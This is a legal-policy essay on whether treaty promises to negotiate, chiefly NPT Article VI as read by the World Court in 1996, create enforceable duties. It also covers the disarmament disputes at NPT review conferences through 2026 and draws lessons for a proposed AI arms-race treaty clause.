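Other states can use *Pulp Mills* as a precedent only if its reasoning goes beyond the 1975 Statute, and some of it does. The judges relied on the general principle of good faith and on the requirement from the North Sea cases that talks be meaningful. They also said the Statute was perfectly in keeping with international law on the subject. The point that building during talks makes them pointless is common sense and could apply to any negotiation.

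But most of the ruling depends on the Statute's wording. Article 9 allows a state to go ahead if its neighbor raises no objection within the time limit, which implies that it must wait until then. The judges also held that the standstill ended when the negotiating period did, because the Statute did not provide for a longer one. If good faith alone had required Uruguay to wait, it is hard to see why the duty should have ended while the two countries were still in dispute. And because Uruguay had conceded that international law forbids a state to carry out a project during the negotiating period, the judges had to decide only whether preparatory work was an exception, not whether the rule was true in general.

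The Interim Accord case, decided the following year, also suggests a narrow reading. The 1995 accord required talks but set no deadline. North Macedonia kept using the disputed name throughout, and the judges found no bad faith. They did not separately discuss whether it should have stopped, so the case is only indirect evidence, but it fits the Lake Lanoux award well. Judges are reluctant to infer a standstill with no time limit because it would be close to a veto rather than a delay.

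Article VI of the NPT and the AI clause that Miotti and Wasil copied from it are more like the 1995 accord than the 1975 Statute, because they set no steps to follow and no negotiating period that must end before a state may act. A state bound by such a clause would probably not breach it merely by continuing the activity under discussion.

A narrower argument might still work. If a government finished what the talks were meant to prevent, the other side could say that nothing was left to negotiate. This argument suits a single project, such as a mill, better than a continuing competition in which there is always another weapon or AI system to discuss.

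### Signing a treaty and then undermining it

Lawyers looking for a standstill sometimes turn to Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It bars a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. For example, a state that had signed an agreement to hand over paintings could not burn them while its parliament was considering whether to ratify.

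Article 18 is of limited use here because it applies only after a state has signed a treaty or otherwise consented to it. In 1966 the UN's legal experts proposed extending it to states that were still negotiating, but governments removed that part at the conference that adopted the Convention. A state that has promised only to negotiate about some future treaty does not yet have a treaty whose purpose it could defeat.

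Even after signature, the duty is weak. A signatory breaches it only by an act that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and an act that the treaty would forbid once in force doesn't necessarily do that. If a treaty capped weapons at 1,000, a signatory that built its 1,001st before ratification could still dismantle it later. A signatory can also end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. The United States did this in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

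Article 18 could matter more for AI if the disputed step were irreversible. If a state signed a treaty against releasing dangerous models and then published one for anyone to download, ratifying the treaty later would not undo the release. China is a party to the Vienna Convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, although American officials accept many of its rules as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as binding.

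### The duty to cooperate on climate change

Customary law might also impose a duty to negotiate without a treaty clause. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice found such a duty in one field, the division of the seabed. The most promising recent source is the Court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which held that states have a customary duty to cooperate to protect the environment.

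The judges based this duty on the UN Charter, a 1970 General Assembly declaration, many environmental agreements and declarations, and what states do in practice. They tied it to a second customary duty, to prevent significant harm to the environment. They reasoned that states acting separately may not achieve anything meaningful against a problem of this kind, so a state that takes prevention seriously has to work with others.

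Burroughs (2026), in *Remarks of John Burroughs*, quotes a later passage saying that the duty requires "sustained and continuous forms of co-operation" and that treaties are a principal way to provide this. The judges added that states don't fulfil the duty merely by making treaties and carrying them out. On this view, a government that refused every kind of joint action on climate change would be breaking the law even if it had never promised to negotiate.

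The duty to cooperate is close to a duty to negotiate, but looser. States can cooperate by sharing information, consulting each other or coordinating their policies, and the passages on the duty do not name an agreement that states must pursue. Bolivia made a similar argument from the Charter in 2018 and failed because the Charter lets states choose their own methods.

Applying the duty to AI would be harder still. The opinion concerns the environment, so it might cover emissions from data centers, but not the danger that people will lose control of an AI system. The evidence of custom came largely from decades of environmental agreements, and AI has no comparable record. The judges also relied on the UN's scientific panel to describe the risk to the climate as "indisputably established". They could not easily say the same about the most serious risks from AI, which experts still dispute.

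A lawyer could argue more broadly from the older rule behind the duty to prevent environmental harm. That rule forbids states to knowingly let their territory be used for acts that violate the rights of others, and it isn't limited to pollution. Burroughs, who works for the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, a group that campaigns for disarmament, suggests that in 1996 the judges were in effect applying a related principle of preventing harm to civilization as a whole. He acknowledges that they did not expressly mention a duty to cooperate. These arguments might help a court interpret a vague clause in an AI treaty, but they are probably too weak to replace one.

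### What a tribunal would ask

If a state complained that another had broken a promise to negotiate, the cases suggest that a tribunal would ask six questions.

1. **Did the state agree to be bound?** Bolivia's case against Chile failed here, because Chile had only expressed willingness to talk.
2. **Did it start talks and pursue them as far as possible?** This is the basic duty from the railway case. It does not extend to reaching an agreement.
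3. **Did it obstruct the talks?** The Lake Lanoux award names unjustified walkouts, abnormal delays and disregard for agreed procedures.
4. **Was it prepared to consider changing its position?** The North Sea cases require this for talks to be meaningful.
5. **Did it take the other side's interests into account and look for a compromise?** *Aminoil* puts this most strongly.
6. **Did it go ahead with the disputed activity when it had promised to wait?** Uruguay did so in *Pulp Mills*, where the treaty set the waiting period.

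A state that accuses another of negotiating in bad faith has to prove it. In the Interim Accord case, the International Court of Justice adopted a strict test from a 1925 arbitration between Chile and Peru over the provinces of Tacna and Arica. The complaining state must show more than the failure of the talks. It may rely on circumstantial evidence, but that evidence must be clear and convincing and must compel a conclusion of bad faith. If an innocent explanation remains plausible, the complaint will probably fail.

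A government accused of negotiating in bad faith can usually offer an innocent explanation, such as that a proposal threatened its security, that it needed more time to study the technical details, or that the other side was equally stubborn. Often this will be at least partly true. The best evidence against the government would be its instructions to its negotiators, which it will normally keep secret. The judges in the Interim Accord case could draw on the views of a UN mediator who had watched the talks, but two governments that negotiate alone have no such witness.

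A determined government can also learn to pass the test by attending every meeting, making proposals it knows the other side will refuse, and offering occasional small concessions. This carries some risk, because the Lake Lanoux list includes systematic refusals to consider the other side's interests. But someone would have to show a pattern over many years and show that the concessions were not genuine.

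*Pulp Mills* is the only interstate dispute described here that ended with a finding that a state had broken a duty to negotiate. The treaty specified when Uruguay had to wait, and the dates on the permits showed that it hadn't, so Argentina did not need to prove what Uruguay's officials were thinking.

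## Did the World Court in 1996 turn the promise into a duty to disarm?

The World Court did not quite turn the promise into a duty to disarm. In July 1996 the Court, formally the International Court of Justice, advised that states must complete negotiations on nuclear disarmament as well as start them. That goes further than the words of Article VI, and further than judges usually go when they interpret a promise to negotiate. But the judges did not say that any state must disarm alone or by a certain date, and their opinion does not bind states. The treaty's text and drafting history mostly support critics of the Court's reading.

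### How the judges reached Article VI

The case grew out of the World Court Project, a campaign to have the Court declare the threat or use of nuclear weapons illegal. An international association of lawyers opposed to nuclear arms launched it with other groups in 1992. Guillaume (1996) recalled in *Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume* that the Court received thousands of letters inspired by these groups.

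The World Health Organization first asked the court about the legality of using nuclear weapons in 1993, but the judges found that the question lay outside the organization's work. On 15 December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". It did not ask about Article VI, but the introduction to its resolution described the complete elimination of nuclear weapons as the only guarantee against nuclear war and noted concern, expressed at an NPT review conference, that progress toward elimination was insufficient.

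The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) fell well short of a complete answer on whether nuclear weapons are lawful. All fourteen judges agreed that no rule specifically authorizes them, and eleven agreed that no rule bans them completely. The judges split seven to seven on the hardest point, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui used his casting vote to decide it. The court held that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether a state might lawfully use them when its own survival was at stake.

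They turned to Article VI only after reaching this deadlock, in six paragraphs near the end.

- **Paragraph 98** explains why they raised it. Continuing disagreement about the legal status of such deadly weapons would harm international law, they said, and the "long-promised complete nuclear disarmament" seemed the best way to end it. If nobody had nuclear weapons, the question they could not answer would no longer matter.
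- **Paragraph 99** contains the interpretation. After quoting Article VI, the judges said the duty goes beyond "a mere obligation of conduct". It is an obligation "to achieve a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith. On this reading the tutor has promised that the pupil will pass.
- **Paragraph 100** describes a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations". It formally concerned the 182 states that were then parties to the NPT. The judges added that virtually every state had been involved when the General Assembly unanimously adopted resolutions on nuclear disarmament.
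- **Paragraph 101** gives examples. The Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. In 1954 the Assembly unanimously called for a draft convention that would prohibit them totally.
- **Paragraph 102** rests the duty on the general principle of good faith, which appears in the UN Charter and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.
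- **Paragraph 103** cites two texts from 1995. One is a Security Council resolution that urged "all States" to pursue the negotiations described in Article VI, and the other is the final document of that year's NPT conference.

The judges then voted unanimously for a formal conclusion, in paragraph 105(2)(F), that there is an obligation to "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to complete nuclear disarmament under international control.

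Only one sentence in all this, in paragraph 99, interprets what Article VI requires. The judges did not discuss the word "pursue", the drafting history, or the Court's earlier rulings on promises to negotiate. Most of the rest shows that disarmament is important and that states have long promised it, which the critics do not deny.

The judges also described the duty both as achieving disarmament, which means that the weapons are gone, and as concluding negotiations, which means that states have agreed on a text they might then fail to carry out. The formal conclusion uses the second description, so the most careful reading is that states owe one another a finished agreement, under which they would then dismantle their weapons. Even the Court's main critic, Ford (2007), points out in *Debating Disarmament* that the judges did not quite say that each nuclear-armed party must disarm.

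### Can "pursue" mean "conclude"?

International lawyers start with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They use drafting records mainly to confirm the result. The Vienna Convention, which sets out these rules, came after the NPT. But according to *The Cases against the Nuclear Weapons States*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, the rules still apply to the NPT because lawyers generally regard them as customary law.

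The ordinary meaning of "pursue" favors the critics, since a person can pursue something without getting it. Article VI also commits the parties to negotiate on measures "relating to" disarmament, not to bring it about.

Christopher Ford, an American arms control official, adds that the drafters wrote firm duties in Articles I to III and could have written that the parties "shall conclude" disarmament talks if they had meant that. He even reads "pursue" as allowing for talks that never take place, because a state may seek them honestly and find no partner.

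The treaty's preamble supports him too. In it, the parties declare an "intention" to end the arms race and to take measures "in the direction of nuclear disarmament", language that Roscini calls aspirational.

The drafting history does too. In it, the superpowers removed Mexico's list of measures and Romania failed to get a stricter duty. Ford adds an earlier example, a joint memorandum from September 1965 in which the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee called for a treaty "coupled with or followed by" tangible steps to reduce nuclear stocks. Some of the eight wanted more, but the text they could all support did not require the treaty to include those steps.

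The Court's supporters have their strongest argument in the treaty's purpose. In his July 2026 remarks, Burroughs argues that the NPT clearly identifies the elimination of nuclear weapons as an objective and provides a route to it: stop the weapons from spreading, negotiate an end to the arms race, and negotiate the elimination of what remains. He considers the finding of a duty of result reasonable and thinks the need to prevent a nuclear catastrophe played a role in it. That need may well explain the finding, but the urgency of an outcome doesn't show that states promised to achieve it.

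A related defense comes from *The Origin and Interpretation of Article VI* (2008), a reply to Ford. It accepts many of his arguments if Article VI is analyzed like a contract provision, but argues that the article is part of the NPT's central bargain and should be viewed largely in political terms. The non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the bomb, and they would get little in return if the others could keep their promise by talking forever.

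In *Misinterpreting the NPT*, Ford (2011) answered a similar argument by saying that negotiators sometimes include a deliberately hollow phrase so that a government that has lost on an important point can save face. A clause can therefore be essential to a deal and still require little. This seems right as a matter of interpretation, and it fits the American records from 1967, in which officials objected to wording that other states could use against them. The unfairness of the bargain is a reason to want a stronger clause, but it is not good evidence that the parties agreed to one.

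Ford was responding to Joyner, a strong legal critic of the nuclear-weapon states. By Ford's account, Joyner's 2011 book nonetheless concedes that the Court's interpretation of Article VI was deeply flawed. Joyner instead argues for a more demanding duty of conduct. In a passage that Roscini quotes, he says states must pursue negotiations "proactively, diligently, sincerely, and consistently".

Ford is too quick to dismiss these words as pleasant-sounding adverbs that add no legal content. A state can break a duty of conduct even if it never promised to conclude a treaty, as the list of breaches in the Lake Lanoux award shows.

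The "precise result" still matters even if Article VI does not require states to achieve it, because the article names nuclear disarmament as the subject of the talks. A government that attended every meeting but refused on principle to discuss elimination would not be pursuing negotiations on disarmament, and would probably be in breach.

### Who is at fault if the talks fail?

Ford's second main objection is that the Court's test is incoherent when applied to one state. Suppose the United States offers an honest disarmament treaty and Russia refuses to talk. There is no treaty, so on the Court's reading the United States has not done what Article VI requires, even though it could do nothing more. Ford allows that one might hold the parties collectively in violation. He also thinks it would be foolish to make a state disarm while its rivals kept their weapons.

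This objection is weaker than it seems, because a duty to conclude an agreement can make sense even when performing it requires another party. Article III, for example, requires non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which they can't do alone. If the agency refused to sign, the state would have a good defense.

The better version of the objection is that Article VI is too imprecise to oblige states to conclude a disarmament treaty. Roscini notes that a promise to conclude a treaty must be precise enough to create a valid obligation. Article III specifies much of what a safeguards agreement must achieve, and a state negotiating one has a single willing partner. A disarmament treaty would need the consent of several armed rivals, and Article VI specifies almost nothing about its contents. It doesn't set out who disarms first,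 how fast, or what happens to a state that cheats.

A court could preserve the duty of result by excusing any state that had honestly tried to meet it. But the court would then be judging conduct again, so the two readings would usually lead to similar outcomes.

| Situation | If Article VI requires conduct only | If it also requires a result |
|---|---|---|
| One state negotiates honestly and its rivals refuse | No breach by the honest state | No result, but the honest state has a strong excuse |
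| Every state negotiates honestly for decades without a treaty | No breach | A collective failure that is hard to attribute to anyone |
| A state attends the talks but rejects elimination as a goal | Probably a breach | A breach |

The second row shows the main practical difference. Decades without a treaty would count against the nuclear-weapon states under a duty of result, and they would have to explain why there was none, whereas under a duty of conduct the accuser has to show what those states did wrong.

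Even this advantage may be lost in court. Opinio Juris' *The Uncertain Adjudicatory Future of Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2021) discusses the Monetary Gold principle, under which the International Court of Justice will not decide a case if doing so requires it to rule first on the conduct of a state that is not taking part. A nuclear-weapon state accused of failing to conclude a treaty could reply that all the nuclear-weapon states were responsible for the failure. A duty to conclude a treaty might therefore be harder to enforce than a duty only to negotiate.

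The conduct reading also has an awkward consequence, which Ford acknowledges. A state that sought talks in good faith during a spiraling arms race would be complying, while states that ended the race without negotiating might technically not be, even though everyone would prefer an end to the race. Ford answers that once a race has ended, there is nothing left to negotiate about it.

### How much weight does the opinion carry?

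Several judges thought the Court had gone beyond the question the General Assembly asked. In a dissent published with the opinion (International Court of Justice, 1996), Vice-President Stephen Schwebel said that paragraph 105(2)(F) did not answer the question and was therefore a dictum, a remark on a side issue that carries little authority. Guillaume approved of the reference to Article VI but wanted it kept out of the formal conclusions. He feared that the judges had ruled on more than the request covered, and he thought they had summarized the parties' obligations unclearly. Fleischhauer (1996), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer*, supported the conclusion but admitted that, strictly speaking, it went beyond the question.

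Ford goes further and suggests the judges may have exceeded their powers, because the Court's statute requires a written request with an exact statement of the question.

In *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, Bedjaoui (1996) rejected the charge that the judges had acted outside their powers. He said that disarmament and the legality of nuclear weapons were very closely linked, and that the rule against going beyond a request did not apply to advisory proceedings. His answer is fairly persuasive. In a lawsuit the rule protects a defendant from losing more than the other side claimed, but an advisory opinion has no defendant. The Assembly had also raised the slow pace of disarmament in its own resolution.

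The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Even if the judges were entitled to discuss a point that the request did not raise, they gave it one sentence of interpretation. Other lawyers have less reason to follow a conclusion when they cannot see how the judges dealt with the obvious objections.

The vote was unanimous, but the judges seem to have understood the conclusion differently. Schwebel voted for it while calling it an "anodyne asseveration of the obvious" if it applied only to NPT parties. His dissent gives Ford only limited support, because his objections to the paragraph did not concern the words "bring to a conclusion". Judge Ranjeva, by contrast, wrote of a "final obligation to produce a specific result", according to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), which summarizes each judge's views. Judge Oda also voted for the paragraph,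 although he thought that the Court should have given no opinion and that eliminating nuclear weapons was a matter for political negotiation.

Ford is right that advisory opinions do not bind states. But they influence later judges, as the Court's mention of Article VI in the Bolivia case showed. A government's lawyers would take a risk by assuming that the next judges to face the question would side with Ford.

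Supporters also rely on what states have said since 1996. The General Assembly has regularly adopted resolutions that repeat the Court's conclusion and call for negotiations to carry it out. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Under the Vienna Convention, a later agreement between a treaty's parties can help to settle what the treaty means. The Assembly's resolutions are not such an agreement, because several nuclear-weapon states have voted against them. They show that most governments support the Court's reading, which is politically useful, but a majority cannot change a treaty's terms for parties that object.

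### Are states outside the NPT bound?

Four nuclear-armed states are outside the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea has withdrawn. Article VI cannot bind them as treaty law, so any duty to negotiate disarmament would have to come from customary law.

The judges left unclear whether the duty binds only the parties to the NPT. In paragraph 100, they wrote that it "formally concerns" those parties. But in paragraph 105(2)(F), they wrote only that an obligation "exists", without naming the treaty or saying who owes it.

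Four judges who voted for the same paragraph disagreed about whom it covered. Bedjaoui thought the duty was universal, and described a general obligation, binding in relation to all states, both to negotiate and to achieve the result. He wrote that after fifty years of at least formal unanimity, it was "not unreasonable to think" that this had become customary law. Fleischhauer also referred to "a general obligation of States". Guillaume, by contrast, described the paragraph as an attempt to summarize the duties of the NPT's parties. Schwebel said that applying it to anyone else would be "a dubious holding", because nobody had argued for it in the proceedings or tested it.

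Burroughs thinks a close reading of the opinion "virtually compels" the universal view. He points to the unanimous Assembly resolutions and the Security Council's appeal to all states. He also cites a text the judges did not mention, in which a 1978 special session of the Assembly unanimously gave nuclear weapons first priority in disarmament negotiations.

So the judges may well have wanted the duty to be universal, but Roscini has strong objections to the claim that it is. He argues that one has to look at the practice of states outside the treaty, and that it does not support such a rule. He would also give particular weight to the states that have nuclear weapons, because they would have to negotiate them away. And he doubts that the unanimity was ever solid, since some non-nuclear-weapon states host nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's arsenal for protection.

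Judge Shi warned in 1996 against giving undue emphasis to the practice of a few powerful states, because all states are legally equal. He was writing about nuclear deterrence and a possible ban on using the weapons, but his point also applies to Roscini's argument. If the states with the weapons can block any customary rule about them, the rule will never bind the states it is meant for. Joyner and the disarmament specialist Jean-Pascal Zanders challenged Roscini, who called their counterarguments excellent in *On the alleged customary nature of Article VI of the NPT* (2014) but still rejected customary status for Article VI a year later.

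The 1996 opinion itself contains the best reason for doubt. The judges found that customary law does not ban the use of nuclear weapons. Large majorities in the Assembly had called for a ban year after year, but states remained deeply divided and many still adhered to deterrence. The disarmament resolutions were unanimous, but governments that voted for them kept and relied on their arsenals, so the evidence of practice was nearly as poor. It is more likely than not that the four states outside the treaty have no legal duty to conclude a disarmament agreement. A weaker customary duty to negotiate is somewhat easier to defend, though it too lacks good evidence of state practice.

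The same caution applies to AI, which has no comparable series of unanimous resolutions. A state that refused to join an AI treaty would almost certainly not owe the duty in the treaty's negotiation clause.

### What an AI clause would give a court to work with

The judges could speak of a "precise result" in 1996 because Article VI names one, nuclear disarmament. Disarmament also has a natural end point, no nuclear weapons, which is clear even though an inspector might struggle to verify it.

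Miotti and Wasil's AI clause, which is about ending and preventing an arms race, sets no such end point. A bold court might treat ending the race as the required result. But the 1996 judges attached the duty of result only to disarmament, not to ending the nuclear arms race, even though Article VI mentions the race first and calls for its end "at an early date".

It would also be hard to say when an AI race had ended, since governments could describe continuing rivalry between their companies as ordinary commerce. Without an agreed end point, a court would probably apply only the usual duty to negotiate honestly. It would also lack most of the kind of material that the 1996 judges used to support their reading, such as half a century of UN resolutions and a treaty preamble about eliminating stockpiles.

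This would matter most in a treaty that let the leading AI states continue above a limit that bound the others. If the other states wanted a court to be able to rule that the leaders owed them more than talks, the clause would have to name a goal, such as a collective pause or a training compute cap that applied to everyone. Even then, the word "pursue" would leave room for Ford's arguments about Article VI.

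Ford remarked in 2011 that a good way to prevent agreement at future NPT conferences would be to spread the word that the resulting texts would be binding. American and Chinese lawyers who had read the 1996 opinion would probably be just as suspicious of any named goal in an AI clause, and might accept one only if the treaty also included a statement that their countries had not promised to reach it.

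## What do non-nuclear states say went wrong, and did it weaken the treaty?

Non-nuclear-weapon states say they made the NPT permanent in 1995 in exchange for promises about disarmament, and that the five nuclear-weapon states have since broken or weakened most of those promises. The five respond that the largest arsenals have been cut deeply and that the world has become more dangerous. Their disarmament record has probably weakened the treaty somewhat by making other states less willing to accept new duties or help enforce existing ones, but there is no good evidence that it drove any state to build a bomb.

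### From a permanent treaty to an expired one

Article X of the NPT required the parties to meet twenty-five years after the treaty took effect and decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. When they met in New York in 1995, the non-nuclear-weapon states had more leverage than at any time since 1968, because a short extension would have let them later review what the nuclear powers had done and decide again.

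Non-nuclear states agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely as part of a package. The parties would finish negotiating a treaty by 1996 to ban all nuclear tests, and would immediately begin talks on a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that bombs require. The five nuclear-weapon states promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their weapons. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which Arab states wanted because Israel was outside the NPT. Reif (2013) finds it hard to believe that the other parties would have accepted the extension if the five had denied any duty to disarm.

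The test ban treaty was ready on time, but thirty years later it is still not in force because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so. In *Requiem for a Treaty*, the former Canadian diplomat Paul Meyer (2026) calls the test ban the NPT members' top priority in 1995. He adds that states have not spent a single day negotiating the fissile material treaty, and partly blames the decision to leave it to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has been moribund since 1996.

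At the 2000 review conference, the parties agreed on thirteen "practical steps" toward disarmament. These included bringing the test ban treaty into force, concluding a fissile material treaty within five years, preserving the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses, and the "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals. The non-nuclear-weapon states now had the kind of specific list that the superpowers had kept out of Article VI, though only in a conference document.

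In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. At the 2005 review conference, the Bush administration resisted references to the commitments made in 2000 and wanted to concentrate on Iran and North Korea. Delegates spent more than half of the four weeks arguing about procedure and agreed on nothing of substance.

The 2010 conference went much better. President Obama had endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and a few weeks earlier he had signed New START, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each. The parties adopted a 64-point action plan. According to *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the plan reaffirmed the thirteen steps but made them part of a larger bargain that also covered non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The plan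 also endorsed holding a conference on the Middle East zone in 2012, but that conference never took place.

The next failure came in 2015, when the United States blocked consensus over a new proposal to hold that missing conference (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and the review conference again ended without an agreed document.

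Many non-nuclear-weapon states had meanwhile pursued a separate treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021. Its supporters present it as a way of carrying out Article VI. But all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks and none has joined, so the ban has not removed any warheads.

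New START expired on 5 February 2026, though Russia had offered to respect its limits for another year. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball 2026) points out that the United States and Russia now have no agreed limits on their arsenals, for the first time since 1972, and that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating to limit or reduce theirs. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, concludes that none of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

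### How many weapons are left

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's nuclear arsenals peaked in 1986 at about 70,300 warheads. In January 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12,241. That total includes retired warheads waiting for dismantlement, so the number in military stockpiles is a better measure of what states could use.

| SIPRI estimates, January 2025 | All warheads | In military stockpiles |
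|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,459 | 4,309 |
| United States | 5,177 | 3,700 |
| China | 600 | 600 |
| France | 290 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | 490 | 490 |
| **World** | **12,241** | **9,614** |

About 3,900 of the stockpiled warheads were on missiles or at bases with bombers, and around 2,100 of those were on high alert.

The world's total of nuclear warheads has fallen by 83 percent since its peak in 1986, but measuring from the peak makes the nuclear powers' record look better. The reduction is a little over two-thirds when measured from 1968, when the NPT opened for signature and there were just under 40,000 warheads. The total kept rising for eighteen years after that, mainly because of the Soviet buildup, even though Article VI called for an end to the arms race "at an early date".

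The cuts have also slowed. In recent years the total number of warheads has fallen mainly because the United States and Russia have been dismantling retired ones, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising again. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that China has added roughly a hundred warheads a year since 2023.

### What happened in 2026

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft of the final document on 6 May and then four revisions. On the last day he decided not to put the text forward because he saw no consensus.

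#### The paragraph on Iran

The immediate cause was one sentence stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. In 2025 and again in 2026, the United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities that were under the agency's safeguards.

Iran objected to being singled out in Viet's first draft, while the United States objected to a passage noting "grave concerns" about the attacks. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026) reported that the first revision dropped that passage, which displeased Iran. The second revision supported a diplomatic solution, but the third replaced this with the sentence about what Iran could never do (Elbahtimy, *One Day To Go*, 2026). Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the Americans insisted on keeping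 language that faulted Iran, and that Iran would not accept it unless the text also mentioned the attacks.

The American delegate said he had been ready to accept the final draft and accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. But Viet said that no single state had blocked consensus and that there were difficulties with more than one section.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. This makes the number of failed conferences a poor measure of anger about Article VI. If the United States and Iran had agreed on the wording of one sentence in 2026, the parties might well have adopted a document that many of them disliked, and the conference would have been counted as a success.

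#### The disarmament language

The changes to the disarmament section are more informative about Article VI. The text shrank from thirteen pages in the first draft to eight in the last. Some of that was tidying, because Viet wanted a short text, but the substance changed too. The table draws on Elbahtimy, Meyer, Sethi and Samudra, and the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026).

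| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| American and Russian arsenals | The two should start negotiating a successor to New START | No mention |
| Humanitarian harm | Catastrophic consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons | Catastrophic consequences of "nuclear war" |
| Preventing nuclear war | Specific measures, such as the lowest feasible levels of alert | Voluntary measures |
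| No first use | A call for the five to adopt it | No mention |
| Security assurances for states without nuclear weapons | A "right" to receive them | An "interest" in receiving them |
| Reports by the five | Interactive questioning at review conferences | A private session, in the next review cycle only |

The main request to the five nuclear-weapon states in the final draft was for "constructive dialogue", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions". Kimball says the five forced out every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. Negotiating is the one thing that Article VI plainly requires, so the five were refusing to restate an existing obligation as a specific commitment. The final draft still referred to Article VI in general terms.

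Sethi and Samudra read the change in wording from "any use" to "nuclear war" as implying that a limited use of nuclear weapons could be acceptable. An American delegate had suggested during the talks that some uses might not be catastrophic. Mexico accused the drafters of trivializing the use of nuclear weapons.

The third revision came closest to what non-nuclear-weapon states wanted on reporting sessions. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states would have faced a session on its national report, with questions collected in advance by the UN. The final draft cut this back, and *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that many delegations attributed the deletions to heavy lobbying by the nuclear-armed states.

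The five nuclear-weapon states did not win every argument. The United States tried to remove support for the test ban treaty from the text, but a large majority of states kept it in. The five also wanted different things. European states, Japan and South Korea had wanted paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, which were dropped, apparently because Russia objected.

Still, governments that were accusing one another of secret tests and reckless buildups worked together to weaken their promises to everyone else. The United States and China could do the same under an AI treaty, since they might both want to keep their obligations vague even if they disagreed about every proposed limit.

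### The complaints and the defense

**Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament.** The other parties have never managed to add one. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026) asked the five nuclear-weapon states to agree promptly on concrete measures and targets, and to report on them in 2028. The initiative's twelve members include Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Poland, as well as Mexico and Nigeria. Several of them depend on American nuclear protection, so the complaint is not confined to critics of the West. The conference's final draft contained no dates.

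The five nuclear-weapon states answer that the security environment has worsened and that nobody can schedule disarmament in advance. Scheinman (2021) describes a similar divide between people who see slow disarmament as bad faith and people who see it as a result of relations between the major powers. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states that includes Brazil, Egypt and Ireland, replied in 2026 that the duty "should not be conditioned by a security context". Sethi and Samudra add that the five largely create the security environment they complain about.

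The defense has some merit. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made agreements harder to reach, and countries that feared Russia had reason to want protection. But this is a better excuse for not reaching agreements than for not holding talks. Washington and Moscow concluded their first strategic arms agreements in 1972, while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War.

The twelve states note that the NPT has no specific mechanism for holding anyone to account on disarmament. They wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to report on their warheads, delivery vehicles and fissile material in a standard format, so that others could compare reports and measure progress. The five, especially the United States, prefer to cite the reductions since the Cold War.

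Those reductions are real and very large, and some came from formal negotiations, as Article VI intends. But almost all were American and Russian, so they are weak evidence about China, whose arsenal is growing. The two sides also disagree about what to count. Many non-nuclear-weapon states care less about totals than about whether the five nuclear-weapon states plan to keep nuclear weapons forever, which they could do even with smaller arsenals.

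The non-nuclear-weapon states lost leverage when the treaty was made permanent in 1995, because they could no longer threaten to let it lapse. They have since insisted that the extension did not give the five nuclear-weapon states the right to keep their weapons indefinitely. The first draft of the 2026 review conference's outcome document included this principle, but the final draft did not, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

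A nuclear-weapon state can reply that the permanent extension also benefits non-nuclear states, because it assures Japan and South Korea, for example, that neither will build a bomb. Any party can still leave on three months' notice, but doing so would frighten its neighbors and invite sanctions, so threatening to leave is much less useful than a scheduled vote on the treaty's future. The timing also supports the complaint, because states finished negotiating the test ban within about sixteen months of the extension, and the five nuclear-weapon states have concluded no disarmament treaty among themselves since.

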